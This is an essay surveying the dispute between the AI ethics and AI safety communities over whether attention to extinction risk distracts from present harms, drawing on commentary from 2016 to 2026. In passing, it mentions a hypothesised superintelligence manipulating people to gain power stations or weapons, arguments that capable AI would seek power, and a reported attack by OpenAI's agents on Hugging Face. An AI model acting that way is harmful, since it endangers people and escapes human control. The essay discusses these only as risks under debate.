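# Do AI ethics and AI safety compete for attention? What each side says of the other, and the evidence

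## The two communities and the claim that they compete

AI ethics and AI safety are related fields of research and advocacy. Both study how artificial intelligence affects society and try to steer it towards good outcomes, but their communities focus on different problems. The AI ethics community works mainly on present harms from AI systems already in use: discrimination, surveillance, fraud, deepfakes (realistic but fabricated images, sound or video), labour abuses and job loss. The AI safety community works mainly on catastrophic risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control. The extreme case is existential risk, which means human extinction or an equally permanent disaster.

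Members of the two communities have argued for years, and loudly since 2023, about whether attention to one concern comes at the expense of the other. The distraction claim is that attention to catastrophic risk reduces the attention or resources given to present harms. The reverse distraction claim is that attention to present harms reduces the attention, resources or credibility given to catastrophic risk. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) reports that he expected to find the two claims about equally common but found the distraction claim far more often. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who places himself closer to the safety side, based this on an informal reading of the literature.

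### Two fields and their origins

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) traces the ethics community to research on algorithmic bias and fairness, machine ethics, critical theory, and science and technology studies (the study of how technologies and societies shape one another). Its members ask, for example, whether software that screens job applicants or sets credit scores treats some groups worse than others, and who should be held accountable when it does. They also study privacy, copyright, disinformation and the energy use of AI systems. The field's best-known venue is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), whose acronym some people use for the whole field. Members work in universities, civil-society groups and sometimes technology companies. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who has been involved in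 much of the dispute, founded a separate institute for such work, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

Bristow and colleagues trace the safety community's roots to control theory problems of the mid-twentieth century, but add that the people now in the field come largely from a single network that aims to reduce existential risk. Observers usually associate that network with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, and with longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions now. The association fits many members, but by no means all.

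The central worry, as Häggström sets it out, is that engineers may before long build a machine that far exceeds humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world. Unless they also give it goals that match human values, it may put other goals ahead of human welfare. Research on how to match those goals to human values is called alignment, a name some people also use for the whole field. Much of the work happens at non-profits such as the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and at the companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The two communities also have different publishing habits. In the notes to the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), nearly all the safety works are books or preprints (papers posted before peer review), while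 the best-known ethics paper comes from the FAccT proceedings.

Bristow and colleagues think the communities differ most deeply over how likely it is that anyone will build AI systems that nobody can control. Safety researchers generally think that someone will eventually be able to build such systems if the technology keeps developing. Ethics researchers generally regard the chance as negligible for the foreseeable future, if not zero. Even people who agreed on the probability could disagree about how a government should spend additional money, because the communities also differ in their values. The safety agenda leans utilitarian and aims to serve the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the ethics agenda gives priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens.

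These are tendencies, and many people do not fit them. Häggström has taught and sat on committees in AI ethics while doing most of his research in AI safety. In 2022 the researchers Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen presented a paper on current AI as a contributor to existential risk at a conference on AI, ethics and society, which puts them in both fields. Others belong to neither. The security experts interviewed in Hall (2026), *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, want tighter oversight because of incidents already on record, and see little value in panic about extinction. Häggström calls accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster, a third pole. Any tally of the money or papers on each "side" depends on how the person counting classifies people like these.

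### Why "near-term" and "long-term" fit badly

Writers have often called present harms near-term issues and catastrophic risk a long-term one. That was reasonable in 2020, when the researcher Ajeya Cotra published what Häggström considers the most ambitious forecast of its day. Her median date for transformative AI, roughly the point at which loss of control would become a real danger, was about three decades away. By 2024 many estimates had shrunk to less than ten years, and Häggström proposed dropping the terms.

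Statements from inside the companies have since made the label "long-term" seem even less apt. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in the company's alignment work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%, according to the Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* He added that he thought the risk from present models was low. His figure is one person's judgement, and Häggström had already noticed that forecasts tend to get shorter the closer one gets to San Francisco and Silicon Valley. But the label should fit what the forecasters expect, and those who fear a disaster in the 2030s or earlier are asking people to consider a risk within their own lifetimes.

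"Near-term" is a poor label for the opposite reason. Bristow and colleagues point out that bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future. They also object that the two terms imply a judgment, since one suggests short-sightedness and the other foresight. The names "ethics" and "safety" have stuck, but they are not much better. Longtermism is itself a position in moral philosophy, and a biased police algorithm is a safety problem for the person it flags.

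### The dispute from 2014 to 2026

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* became the safety community's standard text. Häggström credits it with many of the field's fundamental ideas, though it predates the systems that now dominate the debate. At the time, warnings that AI could cause human extinction came mostly from philosophers and a few well-known scientists, including Stephen Hawking.

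In December 2020 Gebru, co-lead of Google's ethical-AI team, lost her job after she refused to take her name off a paper about the dangers of large language models, the systems that generate text for today's chatbots. Time reports that Gebru says Google fired her and that Google says she resigned. According to Wired, the Google executive Jeff Dean told staff that the paper was subpar and that its authors had not followed the approval process, while Gebru blamed racism, sexism and censorship. The paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", appeared at FAccT in March 2021, with the linguist Emily Bender and Gebru's Google colleague Margaret Mitchell among its authors. The conflict was between researchers and their employer, and the safety community had no part in it, but it left a grievance. Bristow and colleagues report the complaint that companies punished people for raising present harms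 and now invest in, or at least profess to share, the safety community's concerns.

The two communities clashed openly in March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute published a letter that called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The institute dates the letter 22 March, while DAIR says it was published on 28 March. More than 2,000 people signed within days, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, and the count later passed 31,000. The letter's notes cited both Bostrom's book and "Stochastic Parrots" as evidence that AI poses profound risks.

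DAIR (2023), published on 31 March, is a reply from the "Stochastic Parrots" authors, who did not welcome the citation. It agrees with some of the letter's demands, such as watermarks to help people recognise synthetic media, and with the principle that unelected technology leaders should not make such decisions. It objects that the letter directed attention to imaginary "powerful digital minds" and addressed none of the harms already under way, including the exploitation of workers, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* carried similar criticism from Mitchell, by then at the AI company Hugging Face.

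"None" overstates the case a little, because the letter does raise propaganda and the automation of jobs, and it demands liability for harm that AI causes. But it presents the first two as choices still to come, and it doesn't mention the workers who label data or the artists whose work companies took. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published the same day as the DAIR reply, the Future of Life Institute also explained that the pause would not ban the use of systems already on the market, which are the ones doing the present harm.

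Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement does not mention present harms, but in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) the organisation called it crucial to address the harms people already experience. In October, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, jointly proposed three American policies to address both present harms and future threats. The press release and the proposal covered both concerns even though the dispute was at its most public that year.

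The argument was still going in May 2026, when Bender again told the BBC that AI companies use frightening claims to direct attention away from environmental destruction and labour exploitation, according to the Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, including only four months at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in building a language model. He accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) and wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". His post had more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could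 kill us all'*. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about dangers of AI development* (2026).

Coxon's message was not new, and commentators have had to guess why it spread so widely. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, points to the events of the preceding months, above all the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which had already made people outside the industry uneasy. The science writer Philip Ball, in Prospect, also suspects that the message was the last straw for people uneasy about the pace of AI and its effects on daily life.

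The replies made much the same arguments as in 2023. Ball complained that journalists had hardly questioned Coxon's claims, and cited Bender and the science-policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, both of whom had made the distraction claim long before. At the end of September, President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed voluntary safety standards. Two days later, Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, quoted Gebru as calling the result "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules that are supposed to bind them.

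### What there is to compete for

Both distraction claims assume that the competition for attention is zero-sum, or close to it, meaning that one field gains only what the other loses. According to Häggström, if the total attention paid to AI's effects on society is fixed, safety can grow only at the expense of ethics. But if interest in safety increases that total, ethics may also end up with more attention.

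People who say the two communities compete have in mind public concern, news coverage, money, researchers and lawmakers' time, which are probably not equally scarce. Space on a front page and days in a parliamentary session are limited, so one subject may well push out another over a short period. Money is less fixed, because a donor who funds alignment research might never have funded research on bias. Researchers take years to train, but a subject in the headlines can attract students who would not otherwise have gone into AI policy. Nothing obvious prevents a person from worrying about both deepfakes and extinction, though someone who hears only about extinction may well forget about deepfakes. In each case, whether the two concerns compete depends on what one would have received had the other not grown, which nobody can observe directly.

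## The view that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

The distraction claim predates ChatGPT. In October 2016 Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, and the law professor Ryan Calo argued in Nature that fears about the future of AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. They warned that hospitals and courts were adopting AI systems without an agreed method for assessing the lasting effects on people. One example was a program that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It worked well in most cases, but it recommended sending patients with asthma home. This happened because the hospital automatically sent such patients to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the training records as people who needed further care.

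Crawford and Calo devote only a few lines of their article to extinction. They wrote that hypothetical cases had dominated public debate, and that the most discussed was a machine that rules or destroys humanity. They made the same complaint about the trolley problem, the old puzzle about whom a runaway vehicle should hit, which commentators had begun to apply to driverless cars. It offered little help, they argued, with questions such as whether to spend money on public transport instead of driverless cars. They wanted researchers to study the effects of AI on everyone it touches, and funders to pay for such work. They did not try to measure how much attention the thought experiments had drawn from present harms.

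The claim became far more common in the spring of 2023, when Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, had left Google in 2019 after organising staff against a contract to build image recognition for military drones. (Google disputes her account that it forced her out.) In a Fast Company interview that May, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she called Hinton's warnings a distraction from "what's real on the ground and much harder to solve". Her main concern was that a handful of corporations decide what the technology does and whom it serves.

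In June, Nature published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) quotes the editors as calling the extinction narrative fearmongering and comparing it to a magician's sleight of hand. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, wrote an essay for The Atlantic that October titled *AI's Present Matters More Than Its Imagined Future*. Joy Buolamwini, known for documenting racial bias in facial recognition, said, using the safety community's abbreviation, that the "x-risk" that concerned her was the risk of being "excoded", her word for being harmed by AI systems. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of DAIR and Emily Bender listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing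 and health care.

Versions of this argument from 2026 respond to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and some concern much larger harms than a biased loan decision. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* cites reporting by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham that the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to list people to kill in Gaza, and other software to track when those people had gone home to their families. In this account, the systems did exactly what their operators wanted. The article argues that debating AI that escapes human control helps people avoid thinking about AI that obeys. It grants that nobody can entirely dismiss the researchers' fears, and calls for governments to nationalise the AI companies.

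### How the attention would be lost

These writers agree that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms, but they give several explanations of how it does so. Calo returned to the subject in a 2023 essay for Undark, reprinted by The Wire Science, that asked why society cannot deal with both concerns at once. He answered that in theory it can, but money and attention are finite, so raising a speculative risk above an immediate one has an opportunity cost. He thought the Center for AI Safety had partly admitted this by choosing the word "priority".

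Losing attention to present harms matters more if there is little time to act on them. In an internal note she wrote when she left Google, Whittaker warned of a "short window" for setting limits before companies build AI into the infrastructure, as Context reported in June 2023. If she is right, a legislature that spent two years on extinction would return to present harms too late to set those limits, because employers, police forces and hospitals would already depend on the systems.

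Talk of extinction could also draw funding and legislators' time away from present harms. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making. It cites $336 million that Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, directed to safety research. It also reports that the funder's fellowship programme placed a fellow with Martin Heinrich, later one of four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows that the safety community had access to an influential senator. It would show that present harms lost attention only if Heinrich would otherwise have spent more time on them, and the paper offers no evidence on that.

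In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) introduced the eighth of the Senate's nine AI forums as the one on long-term risks and doomsday scenarios, with an hour for the risks and another for possible solutions. As a rough measure of attention, one forum in nine is a modest share, though speakers may well have raised extinction at the others too. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues more broadly that political energy in several countries focuses on speculative future systems. It cites the British taskforce on the most advanced models, but concedes that the EU's AI Act tries to regulate present harms.

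Talk of extinction can also make present harms seem less serious. When CNN asked Hinton about Timnit Gebru's concerns, he replied that they were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Whittaker found this stunning. She told Fast Company that the harms fall hardest on black people, women, disabled people and people in insecure work, and that she took his answer to mean they posed no threat to Hinton himself.

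Loi and colleagues trace this ranking to the longtermist method of multiplying the probability of an outcome by the number of people it would affect, including people not yet born. If a trillion people might live in the future, a 1% chance of extinction counts as much as the loss of ten billion lives, which is more than everyone now alive. No hospital or anti-discrimination law can match that. Rights also don't fit naturally into the calculation, because a large enough benefit elsewhere can't outweigh a right. Loi and colleagues write that the two concerns could in theory inform each other, but not while one side uses a framework "designed to override the other".

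That is a good objection to longtermism, but not everyone who fears extinction relies on longtermism. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% implies an expected loss of more than 800 million of the eight billion people alive today, without counting future generations. Anyone who accepts his figure will rank extinction very high. Loi and colleagues would answer that such figures are personal judgements about something that has never happened, unlike the frequencies from repeated coin tosses. They are right about that, but then the disagreement is about how likely a catastrophe is, and whether talk of extinction is a distraction depends on the answer.

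The last route is through whom the press treats as an expert. In Prospect, Philip Ball blamed the uncritical coverage of Coxon on an assumption that the people who make the technology must know it best. When Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter's only reply was "Wow". Bender similarly complained that the news believes people in the industry too readily, whether they promise wonders or disaster, and puts the industry's critics in a "sceptics box". Whittaker had observed in 2023 that the people who raised specific concerns earliest were mostly women, particularly black women, and that the press took notice only when it heard from "the father".

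Hanna and Bender think the problem begins with the research. They say company laboratories publish reports that outsiders cannot check, such as OpenAI's account of GPT-4, which did not describe the training data. People who fear a catastrophe then cite these reports as evidence of how powerful the systems are, and regulators turn to imaginary scenarios. The complaint about secrecy is fair, and it would hold even if every warning were sincere. But it doesn't apply to everyone who warns of catastrophe. Huw Price, the philosopher who replied to Nature, points out that they include leading scientists at universities as well as in industry.

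Of the mechanisms, this one depends least on a fixed supply of attention. Newspapers could double their coverage of AI and still quote the same few people, so researchers who study present harms would gain little from the extra coverage.

### The causal account in Noema

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Blake Richards, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, Guillaume Lajoie and Dhanya Sridhar explain more fully than anyone else how a warning about extinction would do damage. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, and the other three are academics in Montreal. The four wrote after the May 2023 statement and objected mainly to its demand that the risk of extinction become a global priority.

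One argument for this view starts from the premise that extinction by a rogue AI is possible but very unlikely. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a machine that killed us all would also destroy itself unless mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories already ran without human workers. Nobody can automate all that unnoticed. Each large step towards such an economy, and any decision to give AI control of weapons of mass destruction, would be a chance to reassess the risk, and people would have time to give it higher priority when it became more realistic.

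The argument about distraction then runs as follows.

1. Governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many risks, and funders have to choose.
2. A global priority stands near the top of the list by definition, so anything that becomes one takes resources from something else. A large asteroid could also wipe out humanity, and we spend little on preventing that because other problems are more pressing.
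3. It does not help to declare everything a priority. Attention is finite too, and people take cues from one another about what deserves it, so public discussion tends to collect around one subject.
4. Regulators and researchers who have superintelligence in mind will design rules that fit other problems badly. A limit on the open release of AI models might keep a dangerous system out of circulation, but it could also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. If researchers have to fill in questionnaires about existential risk, they may spend less time asking whether their results are reproducible or their models biased.
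5. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so extinction beats every other concern however unlikely it is. The authors compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad.

They conclude that giving priority to extinction may weaken our ability to deal with known risks, but that "the converse is not true". Work on present problems also guards against some paths to extinction. To get power stations or weapons, a superintelligent machine might have to manipulate people into providing them, and we can already fight manipulation by today's scammers.

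The first two steps are hard to deny, but they do not establish which issues lose attention. Richards and colleagues themselves say that a campaign about extinction could take attention from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration. Present harms from AI lose out only where legislators or funders divide a fixed amount of time or money set aside for AI, as a parliamentary committee with a few weeks for one AI bill probably does.

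Through cue-taking, talk of extinction could also lead people to AI's other problems. The paper says that talk of rogue superintelligence could at least draw policymakers' attention to AI safety, but raises the worry that it might backfire. I think the point about badly fitting rules is the best part of the account, because it doesn't assume that the total amount of attention is fixed: a parliament could pass twice as many AI laws as before and still write them for the wrong kind of system.

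Price replies that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it, a point he thinks Nature's editors overlooked. He accepts that reasoning from tiny probabilities of enormous losses leads to absurd results, but says this objection doesn't apply to AI because the probabilities people claim are far from tiny. So the asymmetry that Richards and colleagues describe depends on their premise that checkpoints will give years of notice, which would make it sensible to wait. Waiting is a gamble if the checkpoints might fail or pass too quickly.

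Richards and colleagues want some research on existential risk to continue. They believe that most researchers who raise the alarm are sincere but have not considered the side effects. Their argument does not depend on anyone profiting from the warnings. Some people who once worried that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms no longer do, including the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan.

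### Whom the warnings serve

Other critics go further and claim that extinction warnings serve the AI companies. Calo asked in 2023 why the people who build and profit from AI were leading the call to worry about it, and offered two answers. First, a company has to pay staff and sometimes give up business to deal with bias, surveillance and lost jobs, but it can respond to a hypothetical extinction at less cost, with white papers, workshops and donations to computer science departments. Second, the warnings advertise AI, because a technology that could end humanity must be very powerful, and any firm or country without it may fear being left behind. Calo still believed that most of the people who signed the statement were sincere.

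*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with the tobacco industry. In December 1953, American cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to discuss the evidence that smoking was harmful. They decided to call for more research rather than attack the findings directly, and other industries later copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives are doing something new, since even the nuclear industry always played down the chance of a disaster. They talk about a much larger future harm instead of asking for more evidence of present harm. This makes the present harm look small and suggests that only they can control what they have made.

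Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In early 2023 politicians were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information, and the EU was negotiating the AI Act. Then the open letters appeared, and in September the President of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the warning about extinction and, moments later, praised the voluntary rules that companies had agreed to in the United States. Kayser-Bril also notes that none of the executives who called for a pause in March 2023 paused. But a company that stops alone falls behind the others, which is why the letter asked all of them to stop together, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic never signed it. He writes that the executives may have secretly agreed on a plan, but that they more likely saw how well the extinction story worked and kept telling it.

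People on the political right who want less regulation have made a similar accusation. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen warned in June 2023 that the rules under discussion could create a "cartel" of approved AI vendors, protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn’t just polarized*, noted that this was close to Whittaker's suspicions, although Andreessen wanted everyone to build AI as fast as possible. The Nation reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and adviser to President Trump, later accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

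Both camps speak of regulatory capture, but they expect companies to do nearly opposite things. Calo and Kayser-Bril think companies warn about the distant future to avoid binding rules now, which would lead them to resist laws and prefer voluntary promises. Andreessen and Sacks think companies warn because they want binding rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, came close to holding both views in 2023. He told VentureBeat that the extinction narrative helps companies argue that they should write the rules, and that OpenAI could meanwhile threaten to leave the EU if it didn't like the rules there.

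### What the companies did

In 2023 OpenAI behaved much as Calo would have expected. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told a Senate committee in May that a new agency should license the most capable models. The same month he suggested that the EU's draft AI Act might force his company out of the EU, and a few days later he signed the statement on extinction. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial Intelligence and the Ever Receding Horizon of the Future* points out that the draft dealt with present concerns such as privacy, copyright and police use of AI. Altman soon withdrew the threat, but Time reported in June, from documents obtained from the European Commission, that OpenAI had privately lobbied to weaken the Act so that its general-purpose systems would not automatically count as high-risk.

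The companies took different positions in 2024 on California's Senate Bill 1047, which addressed the risk they had warned about. For models that cost more than $100 million to train, state senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers to adopt plans to prevent catastrophes, such as mass casualties, and would have let the state's attorney general sue them. OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing in an August letter to Wiener that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set the rules. Google and Meta objected too. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it wasn't certain. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, supported the bill. Newsom vetoed it in September.

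This record fits neither accusation well. The bill's cost threshold exempted small companies, so a firm hoping to use safety rules against start-ups would have gained little from it, and most of the large firms opposed it. The record also counts against Loi and colleagues' argument that longtermist ethics focuses on risks that "don't threaten current business models", since OpenAI, Google and Meta evidently thought that a law against catastrophe could cost them something. Calo can fairly reply that warnings cost companies nothing until someone turns them into law, and that he would have predicted OpenAI's objection at that point.

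The companies still differed in 2025. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder Californian successor bill that passed, while OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had already accepted the EU's code of practice or a federal safety agreement. OpenAI had also asked the White House for protection from state AI laws, and Altman now told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. When Congress considered a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against it in the New York Times. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

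Political donations show the split most clearly. In August 2025 Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a group of political committees with more than $100 million in commitments, to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had sponsored a bill on catastrophic risk. Meta funded committees of its own. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger rules. If extinction warnings served the whole industry, it would be odd for so much of its money to go towards defeating a politician who acted on them. The warnings may still serve Anthropic, which markets itself as the careful company and was the only company Sacks accused.

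By September 2026 the leaders were asking for more than they had in 2023. Reuters reported on 9 September, a day after Coxon's post, that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety rules. Amodei published an essay that week called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman agreed with its aim. Arc Digital described this as a call by company leaders for a collective slowdown, and warned that apocalyptic talk remains a useful distraction for anyone who opposes proven ways of regulating technology. But the standards the companies signed at the end of the month were only voluntary. A collective slowdown would also suit companies that are already ahead, because their rivals would have to slow down too. However, a worried executive who could not safely stop alone would make the same proposal, so it is weak evidence of motive.

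### Benefit, intention and truth

The argument about company interest often treats three claims as one: that companies gain from the warnings, that they issue them for that reason, and that the warnings are false. The first is plausible for some companies at some times. OpenAI probably gained in 2023 from seeming both powerful and responsible. But the warnings also led to legislation that it had to fight, and nobody has worked out whether it gained overall.

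Intent to distract is much harder to prove. Historians can describe the tobacco industry's strategy in detail because lawsuits forced the companies to release millions of internal documents, and nobody has published anything comparable from an AI company. Whittaker refused to sign either of the 2023 letters because some signatories had the power to stop and did not, so she thought the letters were not in good faith. Calo, like Richards and colleagues, makes the distraction claim just as firmly but thinks most signatories meant what they wrote. Many signatories also had no AI product to sell. Hinton left his job at Google to speak more freely, and Yoshua Bengio works at a university. Some industry insiders also do not support the warnings. Agüera y Arcas, who put his name to the most detailed version of the distraction claim, is a Google executive, and by the critics' own reasoning readers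 should ask whether that argument serves Google's interests.

A warning can be true even when the people giving it profit from it. A company that makes vaccines profits from warning of an epidemic, and the epidemic may still come. Price draws on the Challenger disaster of 1986, when managers at a NASA contractor overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make the seals on the space shuttle's boosters fail. He advises ignoring attacks on the motives of people who warn, unless those motives affect the credibility of their advice. With AI they sometimes do, because outsiders who cannot check a forecast have to decide how far to trust the forecaster. A motive to exaggerate is a reason to trust that forecaster less and to look for others without such a motive, but it does not justify putting the risk at zero.

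## The view that present-harm concerns hold back work on catastrophic risk

If attention is limited, an hour that a legislator spends on deepfakes leaves less time for extinction, just as an hour on extinction leaves less time for deepfakes. Richards and colleagues said that their argument does not hold in reverse, because work on present problems also blocks some paths to catastrophe. Some members of the safety community disagree, saying that present harms draw attention from a far larger danger, that the word "safety" now covers too much to convey that danger, and that its association with ethics has kept them from being heard in Washington.

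Häggström found such complaints much rarer than the claim that talk of catastrophic risk distracts from present harms. He cites only Hinton's comparisons and a snide remark in 2020 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a pioneer of the safety field. Safety researchers complain to him about being told to stop talking about extinction, but almost never about the work that ethics researchers do.

### Ranking by stakes

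In the week of the 2023 extinction statement, Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, appeared on the American news programme Democracy Now! with Yoshua Bengio and Tawana Petty of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against discrimination by AI systems (*Artificial Intelligence “Godfathers” Call for Regulation*). After Petty described false arrests, police surveillance of protesters and discrimination in medicine, the presenter asked Tegmark whether talk of extinction distracts from such harms. He supported everything Petty had said and compared the supposed choice between the two to giving up cancer prevention because it distracts from stroke prevention. He then added, in a remark critics still quote, that "once we're all extinct, you know, all these other issues cease to even matter", and asked everyone to work together on all the issues.

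*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) quotes only Tegmark's words about extinction, as if he had dismissed a question about surveillance. He does rank extinction first, but he was arguing that the two concerns do not compete.

Hinton told CNN that Gebru's concern was less "existentially serious" than his, and three months later Rolling Stone asked if he stood by that. He answers in Rolling Stone India's *These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI* (2023) that machines replacing us as "the apex intelligence" would threaten humanity more gravely than biased systems do, "even though bias and discrimination are happening now and need to be confronted urgently". Häggström complains that Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres cut the last clause when they quoted him. Silva and Oduro cut it too. Hinton still puts extinction first in the full sentence, but he wants urgent work on both.

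Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a stronger version of this view in *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that companies are spending tens of billions of dollars to make AI more capable, while investors do not put that kind of money into creating superviruses. They expect AI to bring wealth and power up to an unknown threshold at which it kills everyone, and they think an American child born today is more likely to die from AI than to finish high school. Even so, they write, "We aren't saying that other issues should be ignored."

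A forum post, *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues*, lists other common arguments for putting extinction first, although its author rejects them. One is that we already have laws against present harms but few rules on extinction. This is a better argument than pointing to the size of the disaster, because it concerns what an extra hour of a legislator's time would achieve. The author replies that lawyers who draft a bill on extinction may leave out present harms, but the same objection applies to a bill on hiring software, whose drafters may leave out extinction.

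### What the arithmetic can and cannot show

The argument from stakes multiplies the probability of a harm by its size, the expected-value reasoning that Loi and colleagues criticise in longtermism. An example with invented numbers shows how it ranks the two concerns, even without counting future generations. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, which is an expected loss of 80 million lives. Suppose also that AI systems are certain to seriously harm ten million people over the same period, and that ten such harms count as much as one death. The present harm is then equivalent to one million deaths. The expected loss from extinction is 80 times larger, and it remains larger as long as the probability of extinction is above one in 8,000.

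A funder chooses between projects, however, and the better project does not always address the larger problem. Suppose $10 million of safety research would lower the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.9999%, a reduction of one in a million. That would save 8,000 lives in expectation. If the same money would prevent 1% of the present harm, it would do as much good as saving 10,000 lives, so the funder should spend it on present harm. If the research were ten times as effective, the funder should choose it instead. Nobody can measure the research's effect on the chance of extinction precisely enough to tell these two cases apart.

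Neither calculation shows that work on present harms displaces work on safety. The figures would be the same if the money for present harms came from a civil-rights foundation that would never have funded alignment research, in which case safety would have lost nothing. Expected value can be used to estimate how much a loss of attention would matter, but not whether one has occurred. If anything, the ranking supports the distraction claim, because people who accept the ranking have a reason to move money away from present harms.

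The probabilities are also very uncertain. According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, Hinton put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years at 20%, but cautioned that "these numbers are all just gut feelings". Uncertainty alone does not reverse the ranking. In the example above, present harm would come first only if a 20% estimate of extinction were more than a thousand times too high, so critics need a reason to think the chance is that small.

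One possible reason is that the standard arguments for catastrophe are weak, including the argument that a capable machine would seek power whatever its goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if such doubts are right, poverty, global health and climate change would gain priority along with the immediate harms of AI. So the AI ethics community could not count on receiving whatever the safety community lost.

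### People harmed now

Many critics object to the ranking itself. Silva and Oduro argue that whoever does the calculation also decides what counts as a catastrophe, and that harm to one group, such as racism against black people, never counts as one. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, asked in Fast Company Middle East whose needs come first in discussions of risk, since present harms fall so unevenly. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Twitter's ethics team until Elon Musk bought the company, told Rolling Stone that people who worry about extinction tend to be wealthy, white or male enough to escape structural inequality.

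The calculation counts everyone equally, and extinction would also kill the people whom AI harms today. Even if each of the ten million harms in the example counted as much as a death, extinction would still rank eight times higher. A critic has to reject adding up harms across people, perhaps because they think justice requires us to help those who are already worst off before we reduce a risk to everyone. That is a respectable position in moral philosophy, but better forecasts will not settle the disagreement because it is about values.

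Some of the anger at Hinton was less about philosophy than about his silence at Google. Margaret Mitchell told Fortune (2023) that she was upset he had not spoken out during his decade in a powerful position there, especially after Gebru lost her job. Hinton told Rolling Stone that he had never dealt with Gebru at Google and kept quiet because colleagues he trusted disagreed about what had happened.

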